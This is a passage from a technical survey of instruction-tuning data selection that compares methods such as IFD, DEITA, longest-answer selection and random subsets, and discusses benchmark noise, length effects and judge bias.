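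*From Quantity to Quality* had ChatGPT rate 100 examples sampled from the top 5% of Alpaca by score and 100 from the bottom 5%. ChatGPT rated the high-scoring instructions as broader, more complex and more demanding of knowledge, but less clear and less simple.

Wang and colleagues' survey includes a 5% subset of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, selected using the difficulty score IFD. This subset scored 1.04 against the full pool, compared with 0.9 for a random 5%, so most of the benefit of selection came from offsetting the loss a random subset would have caused.

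A similar method measures difficulty during training. In *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024) measure what share of the total drop in each answer's perplexity happens in the first epoch. They keep the examples with the smallest share, which the model learns late. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, Llama-2-7B trained on 3% of Alpaca beat the same model trained on the full pool 57.6% of the time. The win rate was 56.7% with 10% of the data and 56.5% with 33%. The smaller OPT-2.7B, trained on 3%, beat its full-pool version only 47.1% of the time. Mekala and colleagues conclude that larger models need fewer examples. The win rates aren't corrected for length, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from longer answers.

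### Keeping the longest answers

Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. These answers average 257 tokens, five times the Alpaca average. GPT-3.5 graded most of the examples 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold.

They tuned Llama-2-7B on this subset, on all of Alpaca, on LIMA and on the 1,000 examples with the highest GPT-3.5 grades. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models on 1,030 prompts from five test sets. The longest-answer model's own answers averaged 225 tokens. The first three columns of figures are percentages:

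| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses | Other model's mean answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 72.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 86 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 with best grades | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 100 |
| LIMA, 1,000 | 46.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 212 |

Length could explain much of the first result, because the winning model's answers were 2.6 times as long as the full-pool model's. This is more likely because GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to rate the "level of details" as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and a longer answer has more room for detail.

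Answer length can hardly explain the win over LIMA, since the two models' answers differed in length by only 6% on average. With Mistral-7B, the model trained on the longest answers beat LIMA by 44.2% to 33.9%, even though its own answers were shorter (184 tokens versus 208). But with Llama-2-13B, LIMA won by 44.3% to 36.2%. Moon and colleagues also found that which of the two training sets did better depended on the training settings. The evidence supports the claim that a crude rule can find 1,000 examples about as good as LIMA's, but not that they are reliably better.

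In one of several checks on the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues prevented the Llama-2-7B models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. Answers then averaged 199 tokens for the model trained on the full pool and 202 for the model trained on the longest answers, and GPT-4 still preferred the second model's answers by 66.3% to 17.4%. This is a weak control, because a model forced to continue after it has finished will probably produce filler.

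In a second check, Zhao and colleagues prompted the full-pool Mistral-7B to write a set number of paragraphs, which raised its average answer to 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on the longest answers. The longest-answer model still won by 56.3% to 23.2%, but its lead fell from 69 points to 33, as it had previously won by 78.8% to 9.5%. A similar adjustment cut its lead over the model trained on the best-graded examples from 53 points to 13. Zhao and colleagues call their checks conclusive evidence that length bias does not explain the results. The longest-answer model does keep an advantage when answers are of similar length, but length seems to account for half or more of its original lead. That estimate would be too high if the paragraph instruction also improved the other models' answers in other ways, which it may have done.

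In a third check, they doubled the maximum answer length on AlpacaEval 2.0. For their best Llama-2-7B model, this raised the average length from 1,801 to 2,478 characters without improving the win rate. However, raising the limit only extends answers that had reached it, and many of those were probably repetitive. Finally, people who were told to ignore length compared the longest-answer model with the full-pool model on 100 prompts. The longest-answer model had a win rate of 71.0% in 425 judgements. This is the best evidence that the difference was not just a quirk of GPT-4's judging, although length may still have influenced people's choices.

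### The same models on the four benchmarks

The large lead over full Alpaca almost disappears on the standard benchmarks when the base model is Llama-2-7B. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are raw win rates.

| Base and training set | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untuned | – | – | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 2.74 | 3.74 | 47.0 | 53.9 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 with best grades | 2.69 | 3.63 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
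| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 3.16 | 3.96 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| LIMA, 1,000 | 2.74 | 3.95 | 46.7 | 56.4 |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | – | – | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 3.42 | 5.35 | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 with best grades | 4.91 | 6.06 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 7.13 | 5.80 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LIMA, 1,000 | 6.76 | 6.18 | 62.9 | 63.5 |

For Llama-2-7B, a 57-point lead in direct comparison shrinks to 0.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.2 on MT-Bench, both well within sampling error. AlpacaEval 2.0 hardly separates models with win rates this close to zero. On MT-Bench, a model trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples scored 3.74, the same as one trained on the full set, while one trained on the 1,000 shortest answers scored 1.78. Almost any subset would therefore have matched the full pool on MT-Bench, unless it consisted entirely of very short answers. But in direct comparison,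 with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the longest-answer model beat the random one by 72.1% to 9.9%.

On MMLU and ARC, how the small sets compare with the full pool depends on the base model. On Llama-2-7B, the longest-answer set is 1.3 points below full Alpaca on MMLU, about the limit of sampling error, and 2.2 points above it on ARC, well within the error. On Mistral-7B, it leads by 3.9 points on MMLU and 5.8 on ARC. But no tuned model in the table scores higher on MMLU than the untuned Mistral, and full Alpaca lowers its score by 5.1 points. Training on the small sets took about 117 updates at half the learning rate, compared with 1,219 updates for the full pool. Where the small sets score higher on MMLU, it may simply be because they changed the base model less.

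Features of style other than length also affected the judge's scores. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 longest answers with better structure and detail, Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter. MMLU rose by only 1.1 points. The rewritten set is no longer a subset of Alpaca, so this gain came from better answers and is not evidence about selection.

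The longest-answer rule also helped less on a pool whose answers were already long. Evol-Instruct's 70,000 examples average 265 tokens and were made by rewriting simple instructions into harder ones. A model trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers beat one trained on the full set by 44.8% to 31.5%, a lead of 13 points compared with 57 on Alpaca.

### The same comparison in 2026

Researchers still use Alpaca as a test pool for new selection methods. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, introduce GradFiltering, which watches how a small model learns each example. They train five versions of GPT-2 on the pool and record the gradient for every example, meaning how strongly it pushes the model's parameters to change. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

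$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1} \times \frac{1}{V_2}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average sizes of the gradient in the first and second epochs, and $V_2$ is the variance among the five versions in the second. An example scores highly if its push weakens as the models learn it and the versions agree about how strong the push is.

The table gives winning scores for 10% subsets against the full pool, from training that updated all of the model's weights. Each score is an average over two judges, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, on 298 prompts from two test sets. The IFD scores come from GPT-2, which takes less compute to run than the model being trained.

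| Pool and base model | Random | IFD | GradFiltering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-13B | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama-2-13B | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

With so few prompts, each score is uncertain by about ±0.1, so the table doesn't establish that GradFiltering is better than IFD. Both beat the random subset in all four rows. The random subsets come within 0.07 of the full pool with a tenth of the examples and updates. Using Alpaca-GPT4's better answers reduces the advantage of selection for the 7B model but not for the 13B one, so the pattern in AlpaGasus's results doesn't hold everywhere. IFD may keep its advantage there because it selects for demanding examples more than it screens out errors.

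Llama-2-7B scored 1.15 when trained on the 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 chosen by IFD, 1.01 on the 5% chosen by GradFiltering and 0.92 on a random 5%. Five people compared 13B models trained on GradFiltering's 10% subsets with models trained on the full datasets. They preferred the GradFiltering model 44 times to 37 on Alpaca and 49 to 43 on Alpaca-GPT4, margins that could easily be chance. Yuan and colleagues don't report MMLU or ARC, so their study covers only judged chat quality.

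Han and Huang measure both. Their method relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from an example in its prompt without any training. They put each candidate in front of several related but varied examples and measure how much it lowers their IFD. The best candidates are those that help most, with extra weight for helping less similar examples, and the method skips any that are too close to one already chosen. GPT-4.1-mini compared models trained on 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 with models trained on all of it:

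| Base and training set | Winning score | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all | 1.00 | 61.8 | 53.0 | 4.30 | 5.65 | 13.19 |
| IFD, 10% | 1.20 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 4.84 | 7.58 | 14.85 |
| In-context method, 10% | 1.22 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 4.88 | 7.50 | 14.42 |
| Mistral-7B, all | 1.00 | 51.4 | 44.0 | 3.80 | – | – |
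| IFD, 10% | 1.25 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 3.98 | 6.50 | 11.92 |
| In-context method, 10% | 1.26 | 54.7 | 49.4 | 4.18 | 6.26 | 11.35 |

The dashes replace two AlpacaEval figures that are probably copying errors, since they are identical to those for Llama. For Llama, the subsets' gains on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are within sampling error, although they are all in the same direction. The in-context method's gains on MMLU and ARC are larger than sampling error for both base models.

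Han and Huang attribute the full pool's poor results to redundant and noisy data. They have no random baseline on Alpaca-GPT4, so the table can't separate that explanation from the effect of less training. Before weighting and the similarity check, the top 10% by in-context influence shared only 10.1% of its examples with the top 10% by IFD, about what two random subsets would share. The two methods' winning scores are still almost the same, which suggests that the exact choice of examples matters little.

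Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *RICO*. Their method also tests each example in a prompt, but it compares the effect with that of random text of the same length, so that examples don't gain an advantage just by being long. They trained on 1%, 5%, 10% and 15% of the original Alpaca set, and the table gives the range over these four sizes. Their AlpacaEval scores use GPT-4 as both reference and judge, so they are not comparable with those above.

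| Base model | MMLU, all / subsets | ARC, all / subsets | AlpacaEval, all / subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3 / 52.3–55.8 | 40.5 / 44.8–49.9 | 18.7 / 28.0–29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.7 / 63.7–64.7 | 46.4 / 50.0–53.5 | 28.7 / 30.1–37.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.7 / 36.4–40.6 | 41.7 / 40.5–42.7 | 21.8 / 26.8–31.5 |

For every base model, fine-tuning on the subsets gives higher AlpacaEval scores than fine-tuning on the full set. On MMLU, the subsets give higher scores for the two newer models but scores 3 to 7 points lower for Llama-2-7B. Llama-3.1-8B gets its best MMLU score with the smallest subset, 520 examples, which provides only about 12 updates at three epochs and a batch size of 128. That is too little training to have taught the model much, so it probably scores well because it stayed close to the base model.

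The random baseline supports this reading. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.2 on four knowledge tests, including MMLU, after training on a random 15% of the data. It averaged 45.1 when AlpaGasus's method chose the 15%, 44.8 when IFD did, and 41.2 with the full pool. The gain over the full pool came from using less data, and neither AlpaGasus's method nor IFD beat random selection. RICO's own selection did somewhat better, at 46.7. Selection mattered much more on the two instruction-following tests, one of which was AlpacaEval. There the random subset averaged 12.1, AlpaGasus's method 16.4, the full pool 17.2, IFD 20.3 and RICO 25.5.

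Much smaller models show a similar result on knowledge tests. In *Task-Specificity Score*, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026) trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and added up their scores on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. A random 15% of the data gave a higher total than the full set for Llama-3.2-1B (141.8 against 139.4) and Qwen3-0.6B (158.6 against 156.8), and a slightly lower total for Gemma-3-1B (134.3 against 135.2). Their method favours examples whose answers would not suit other plausible instructions. Its best result was a total of 147.3, from Llama-3.2-1B trained on 45% of the data with a version of the method that gives such examples more weight. A random 45% gave 141.2. On MMLU alone, the weighted version scored 37.4 and the random subset 34.8. The gain is probably overstated, because Kadasi and colleagues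 picked that result as the highest across all methods and sizes on the same tests.

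## DEITA's 6,000 examples chosen from a pool of 300,000

Alpaca is an easy pool to improve on because many of its answers are short or wrong. Liu and colleagues tested selection on a better pool. They call both their method and the models they trained with it DEITA (Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment). Their strong pool combines 58,000 ShareGPT conversations, 105,000 UltraChat examples and 143,000 examples from WizardLM, whose developers had ChatGPT rewrite simple instructions into harder ones. They also built a weak pool of 100,000 examples, more than half from Alpaca and the rest from three other public instruction sets, FLAN, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

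### How DEITA scores and filters examples

A chatbot that grades examples one at a time tends to give them all similar, high grades. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 for complexity to the request "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals", and 8, 7 and 8 to three increasingly elaborate versions of it. When it saw the versions together, it scored them 1, 2, 4 and 6. DEITA uses this second kind of grading to train its own scoring models:

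1. Liu and colleagues take 2,000 random Alpaca examples. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction five times, for instance by adding a constraint or a step of reasoning, which gives six versions of increasing complexity.
2. ChatGPT ranks the six versions in a single prompt and scores them from 1 to 5, with 6 for a question too complex to answer.
3. The researchers train LLaMA-7B on these scores, so that it can predict the complexity $c$ of any instruction.
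4. They do the same for answers. ChatGPT improves each answer five times, making it more helpful, deeper or more detailed, and ranks the versions. A second LLaMA-7B learns to predict the quality $q$ of an answer to a given instruction.
5. The two small models score the whole pool. An example's combined score is $s = c \times q$. A conversation gets the sum of this product over all its turns.
6. A program sorts the pool by $s$ and works down from the top. It skips any example too similar to one it has already chosen, and stops when the budget is full.

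The DEITA paper's examples of quality scoring suggest that the ranking favors elaboration. In one, the instruction is to give the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. A one-sentence answer with a title scores 2. The version that scores 5 adds several sentences about how detailed and insightful the book is, but hardly any information.

To measure similarity, LLaMA-13B turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The threshold is 0.9, but the paper's first and final versions apply it differently. The text of the first version keeps an example if its cosine distance from the nearest chosen one is above 0.9. The final version keeps it if the distance is below 0.9, which, taken literally, would let near-duplicates in. The sensible reading is that 0.9 is a cap on cosine *similarity*, which is 1 minus the distance. Chen, Li and colleagues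 (2025) fit this reading in *MIG*, a study of a rival selection method, where they found that 0.9 left too few examples on another pool and raised the threshold to 0.95.

In this invented selection, the budget is three examples:

| Candidate | Score $s$ | Highest similarity to a chosen example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan a week of meals for a diabetic runner on $50 | 4.0 × 4.5 = 18.0 | – | Keep |
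| B. The same request with $60 | 4.0 × 4.4 = 17.6 | 0.97 | Skip |
| C. Three-turn conversation about a broken script | 7.5 + 6.0 + 3.8 = 17.3 | 0.55 | Keep |
| D. Prove that √2 is irrational | 3.5 × 4.0 = 14.0 | 0.48 | Keep |
| E. Name the capital of Australia | 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 | – | Not reached |

The conversation ranks above the proof because the scores of its turns are added together, although no single turn scores more than 7.5. DEITA therefore favours long conversations, and its 6,000 examples probably contain more text than a random 6,000. Training on long conversations may help on MT-Bench in particular, because that benchmark includes follow-up questions.

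### What the quality of the pool changes

Liu and colleagues first tested each score separately. They trained LLaMA-13B on the 6,000 examples that ranked highest on one measure, without the similarity filter, and had GPT-4 grade the model on MT-Bench:

| Examples chosen by | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Highest perplexity of the answer | 4.06 | 1.89 |
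| IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Choosing examples by DEITA's complexity score instead of at random raises the MT-Bench average by 0.43 points on the strong pool and 0.64 on the weak one. Choosing by its quality score raises it by 0.35 and 0.74. Selection helps more on the weak pool because a random subset of it contains many poor examples, while a random subset of the strong pool is already fairly good. The difference between two MT-Bench averages is uncertain by roughly ±0.6 points, so only the gains on the weak pool exceed this margin.

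The choice of pool mattered more than the choice of examples within it. The best score from the weak pool, 5.67, was lower than the score from random examples in the strong pool.

On the weak pool, choosing the longest answers worked almost exactly as well as using the quality score, which took thousands of ChatGPT calls and a trained model to produce. On the strong pool, the quality score did better by 0.25 points. Training on examples with high perplexity, which mostly had very short answers, gave the worst model on both pools. IFD, which had done well on Alpaca, did nearly as badly on the weak pool, even though Alpaca makes up half of it.

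DEITA's scoring method also needs a large pool to choose from. When Liu and colleagues used the complexity score to select from a random 50,000 examples of the strong pool, the resulting model scored 5.73, slightly below one trained on randomly chosen examples. Selecting by the quality score from the same 50,000 gave 5.85, and AlpaGasus's method gave 5.61. AlpaGasus's grades may have been too uniform to separate good answers from very good ones. When ChatGPT graded one answer at a time, it gave all four versions of the answer about the 1940s book 4.5 out of 5.

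To test the similarity filter, the researchers compared subsets with about the same average complexity and quality. The filter raised the MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.17 on the strong pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 on the weak one. Unlike the other gains, this one does not depend on pool quality, perhaps because both pools contain repetition.

### Chat scores and knowledge scores on LLaMA-13B

The full method, which uses both scores and the filter, reached 6.46 with 6,000 examples from the strong pool. The table compares the resulting model with others built on LLaMA-13B. The Open LLM average covers MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short description.

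| Training set | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Open LLM average | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 41.98 | 59.82 | 49.60 | 59.22 |
| Random, strong pool | 10,000 | 6.03 | 71.52 | 60.14 | 47.35 | 55.80 |
| WizardLM | 70,000 | 6.35 | 75.31 | 60.40 | 52.92 | 57.25 |
| Vicuna-1.3 | 125,000 | 6.39 | 82.11 | 60.01 | 52.88 | 54.61 |
| DEITA | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08 | – | – | – |
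| DEITA | 10,000 | 6.60 | 78.01 | 64.27 | 60.60 | 59.47 |

(The paper prints WizardLM's average as 58.96, but its four scores average 60.40.)

LIMA, the random subset and Vicuna score within a third of a point of each other on the Open LLM average, even though LIMA has 1,000 examples and Vicuna has 125,000. The chat benchmarks show a much larger gap. Vicuna's AlpacaEval win rate is almost twice LIMA's, and LIMA also does poorly on MT-Bench.

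The tie on the average is partly a coincidence, because averaging hides differences between these models on knowledge tests. The random subset scores lower than LIMA on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, but an 11-point lead on TruthfulQA offsets this. Vicuna leads LIMA by 3.3 points on MMLU and trails it by 4.6 on ARC, and both gaps are larger than sampling error would explain.

DEITA seems to break the pattern by leading on both kinds of benchmark, but most of its lead on the average comes from its MMLU score. That score, 60.60, is 13 points above the random subset's and close to the 63.6 of LLaMA-65B, a base model five times the size. With the stronger base model LLaMA-2-13B, DEITA scored only 55.33, so the 60.60 may be a mistake. If DEITA had only matched the random subset on MMLU, its lead on the average would be 0.8 points instead of 4.1.

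The LLaMA-2-13B comparison is cleaner because both training sets have 10,000 examples from the same pool. Selecting the examples greatly improved the model's chat scores, as judged by GPT-4, but left its measured knowledge about the same. DEITA beats the random subset by 6.79 to 5.78 on MT-Bench and by 81.1% to 65.2% on AlpacaEval. On MMLU the scores are 55.3 and 55.2, and on ARC the random subset leads by 2.7 points, which is within sampling error.

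A human evaluation gave weaker support. Four colleagues of the researchers compared answers to 100 of LIMA's test prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred DEITA's 6,000-example model 34% of the time and the model trained on randomly chosen examples 23% of the time, a gap that chance could explain. They rated 77% of the comparisons between DEITA's model and Vicuna as ties.

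The size of DEITA's lead over an earlier method, *#InsTag* (2023), depends on who ran that method. *#InsTag* used ChatGPT to label instructions with their topics and intentions, then chose 6,000 examples with many labels from the same strong pool. It reports an MT-Bench score of 6.44 on LLaMA-13B, averaged over three rounds of GPT-4 grading. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with #InsTag's released labelling model and got 6.09. DEITA scored 0.02 points higher than the original run and 0.37 higher than the repeated one.

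### Mistral-7B and its rivals

The best-known DEITA results use Mistral-7B. In the table, "preference training" means a further stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. For the DEITA and Zephyr models that had this stage, the method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

| Model | Instruction examples | Preference pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU | ARC |
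|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, strong pool | 10,000 | none | 5.89 | 56.90 | 58.73 | 55.38 |
| DEITA | 6,000 | none | 7.22 | 80.78 | 61.90 | 57.76 |
| DEITA | 10,000 | none | 7.32 | 81.67 | – | – |
| DEITA with DPO | 6,000 | 10,000 | 7.55 | 90.06 | 60.66 | 66.21 |
| Zephyr, before DPO | 200,000 | none | 5.32 | 75.12 | 61.04 | 57.68 |
| Zephyr-beta | 200,000 | 60,000 | 7.34 | 90.60 | 61.44 | 62.03 |
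| Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | not public | not public | 6.84 | 69.65 | 55.38 | 54.52 |
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | not public | not public | 7.60 | 93.65 | – | – |

Only the random subset comes from the same pool as DEITA's examples, so only that comparison measures the effect of selection. DEITA leads it by a wide margin, 1.33 points on MT-Bench and 24 on AlpacaEval, with 4,000 fewer examples. Its 3.2-point lead on MMLU is also larger than sampling error, unlike its MMLU lead when the base model is LLaMA-2. Liu and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gain to coding, maths and reasoning, which AlpacaEval hardly tests.

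DEITA without preference training nearly ties with Zephyr-beta on MT-Bench but trails it by 10 points on AlpacaEval. Adding DPO closes that gap, so much of Zephyr-beta's lead on AlpacaEval probably came from preference training rather than its larger instruction set. The project's code page, hkust-nlp's *Deita* (2023), lists two models that score higher than DEITA on MT-Bench, OpenChat-3.5 (7.81) and Starling-7B (8.09), but both had training beyond ordinary instruction tuning. On the same page, DEITA's Open LLM average falls from 64.94 with 6,000 examples to 64.00 with 10,000, while its MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores rise slightly.

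### The model trained on the whole pool

Liu and colleagues trained a model on all 300,000 examples, but it is missing from these tables, and its MT-Bench result appears only in a graph. They describe 3,000 DEITA examples as "comparable" to the full pool and give no score for either. DEITA's score rose and then declined as the number of selected examples grew. They take this to mean that even the strong pool has a limited supply of really good examples. The paper's most quoted data reduction, a factor of 100, therefore rests on a curve for one judged benchmark.

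Chen and colleagues later published the full-pool comparison for MIG. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the whole strong pool, on DEITA's released 6,000 examples and on a random 6,000. The judge was CompassJudger-1-32B, an open model.

| Benchmark | All 306,000 | DEITA, 6,000 | Random, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 6.48 | 6.34 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.85 | 4.22 | 3.60 |
| MMLU | 61.05 | 63.36 | 62.31 |
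| ARC | 73.22 | 71.86 | 61.02 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 40.49 | 27.67 | 32.07 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 45.12 | 40.24 | 42.69 |

DEITA's subset roughly matches the full pool on the two chat benchmarks. The MT-Bench gap of 0.3 is within the noise, and the AlpacaEval scores correspond to 34 wins on 805 prompts for DEITA, 31 for the full pool and 29 for the random subset. On MMLU, DEITA beats the full pool by 2.3 points, which is more than sampling error. The model trained on the full pool may have drifted further from its base, since with Liu and colleagues' six epochs and batches of 128 it would have had about 14,300 updates, compared with 281 for DEITA's. On ARC, DEITA and the full pool are close. The random subset is 11 points behind DEITA, which is a real gap even though the scores imply a test of only 295 questions.

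DEITA's subset falls short on maths, scoring almost 13 points below the full pool on GSM8K and 4 below the random subset. Chen and colleagues suspect that DEITA's scores favour long conversations, while maths and coding examples usually have one turn. DEITA sums its scores over turns, which would have that effect. The GSM8K result seems at odds with the gains in maths and reasoning that Liu and colleagues saw on MT-Bench. The base models differ, but GSM8K is probably the better evidence on maths because it has fixed answers, while MT-Bench relies on a judge that can miss mistakes.

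### OpenAI models as selector and judge

OpenAI's models influence almost every step of Liu and colleagues' experiments. ChatGPT wrote much of the strong pool, produced the graded variants and ranked them, and GPT-4 judged the trained models on both chat benchmarks. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 both rate detailed, well-organised answers highly, DEITA selects for those qualities and its models then score higher because of them. The high win rates in these tables suggest that the experiments used AlpacaEval's first version, which has no length correction to limit this effect.

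Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested for a related bias, in which judges favour models trained on answers from the judge itself or from a model in its family. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and had both generators judge the two copies against each other. On average, the win rate each judge gave the copy trained on its own answers was 23.6% higher than the mean of the win rates both judges gave that copy. The excess fell to 8.9% with judges from the same series as the generators, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with older models from the same family, such as GPT-3.5. It was close to zero when the generators were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the bias depends on the pair of models.

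GPT-4 judging text from ChatGPT most resembles the 2.8% case. A bias of that size would add about 2 points to a win rate near 80%, far less than the 24-point gap between DEITA and the random subset on Mistral-7B. The random subset also consists largely of ChatGPT's text, so most of the bias should cancel out in that comparison, though not in a comparison with LIMA, because people wrote LIMA's answers.

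Not every judge appears to favour its own style. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges scored their own answers higher even after it controlled for quality, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of twenty models favoured themselves, nine did the opposite and three were nearly neutral.

The larger risk is in the selection itself, because DEITA's quality score learns ChatGPT's preferences directly, while random selection doesn't use them. Grading the same trained models with an unrelated judge would test this. The closest available evidence is the MIG comparison, which used CompassJudger as the judge. In that comparison, DEITA's 6,000 examples beat a random 6,000 by 0.14 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.62 in Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4. MIG's base model was also newer and stronger, so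 the change of judge may account for only part of the smaller gap.

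## Random subsets as the control

A model trained on a chosen subset can beat the full-pool model even if the selection method contributes nothing. The gain over the full pool has two parts:

$$\underbrace{s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{full}}}_{\text{gain over the pool}} = \underbrace{s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{random}}}_{\text{effect of choosing}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{random}} - s_{\text{full}}}_{\text{effect of using less}}$$

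Here $s$ is the benchmark score of a model trained on each set. In Yang and colleagues' knowledge tests, for example, training on the 15% of Alpaca selected by AlpaGasus raised the score by 3.9 points over training on the full pool, while training on a random 15% raised it by 4.0, so selection contributed −0.1 points.

A random baseline matches the number of examples but not the amount of text. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on training data for models that take images as well as text, therefore adds a second control, a subset of the longest examples. This control tests whether a method does better only because it picks examples with more tokens.

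### Why one random subset is not enough

Some random subsets produce better models than others by chance. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, trained Llama3-8B on five random subsets of 10,000 examples from the same pool, and the models' average test scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. ZIP, one of the selection methods they tested, reached 52.9. It would have appeared 1.3 points better than random selection if the worst subset had been the only baseline, and 1.1 points worse if the best had been.

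Using several random subsets also allows a simple test. If a method is no better than random selection, its subset is in effect one more random draw, so it has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of outscoring all $n$ random subsets. That chance is 25% with three random subsets and 17% with five. Lowering it to the usual 5% takes 19, and hardly anyone trains on that many.

Scores from random subsets vary partly because of which examples are drawn and partly because of the training seed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varied the two separately for random selections of pretraining text. At the smaller of two scales, the standard deviation was 0.26 points from the draw and 0.41 from the training seed. At the larger scale, it was 0.45 from the draw and 0.09 from the seed. Three seeds give only rough estimates, but neither source looks negligible. A chosen subset doesn't vary by draw, but its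 score still depends on the training seed, so it needs repeated runs as well. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining with new seeds changed scores by about twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test.

### Four methods on four pools

Diddee and Ippolito compared selection methods with random subsets in over 60 configurations. They trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four pools: Alpaca, Dolly (15,000 examples written by Databricks employees), Evol-Instruct (196,000) and a reduced FLAN (88,000). The methods were AlpaGasus's grades, IFD, DEITA and choosing the longest answers.

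For AlpacaEval, answers from models trained on random subsets of the same size from the same pool replaced the usual reference answers. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on length-controlled win rate, and its advantage shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The other methods won in some configurations and lost in others. On Dolly, IFD was the best of the four methods at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000.

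Some of these reversals are probably noise. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about ±5.7 points. But at 1,000 examples, win rates against random subsets ranged from roughly 30% to 80%, far beyond that margin, so the choice of examples clearly helped or hurt. At 10,000, the range was roughly 40% to 65%. Larger subsets of the same pool overlap more, and any two sets of 10,000 from Dolly share at least half their examples. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when they selected data for particular tasks, random subsets often lost at small budgets and became more competitive as the budget grew towards 10,000.

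Diddee and Ippolito redrew any random subset that shared more than 30% of its examples with a method's picks. This should have put the random baseline at almost no disadvantage, because a random 10,000 examples from Alpaca would include only about 19% of any other 10,000 chosen from it.

They also trained models on "strict random" subsets, drawn only from examples that none of the four methods would keep at a budget of 10,000. These models did worse than all the others in most evaluations. So the four methods together find useful examples, but an ordinary random subset also includes some of them.

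Results on the other benchmarks conflicted. Random subsets came last on MMLU, but all the scores lay between about 33% and 37%, and Zheng and colleagues had measured 35.2% for LLaMA-7B before any tuning. The chosen subsets of 1,000 examples scored between 34.3% and 35.4%, so they appear to have left the model's knowledge about where it was, while random ones slightly lowered the score. On a wider average that included ARC, random subsets were competitive, especially at larger budgets. For Dolly at 10,000 examples, all the models' averages were within about 0.2 points of each other, too close for their ranking to mean much.

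IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Its scores barely correlated with AlpacaEval win rates at 1,000 examples, and the correlation was almost negative at 10,000. Random subsets were competitive on IFEval even though the reported averages include the weaker strict random runs. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure instruction following, but they would lead a developer to choose different training sets.

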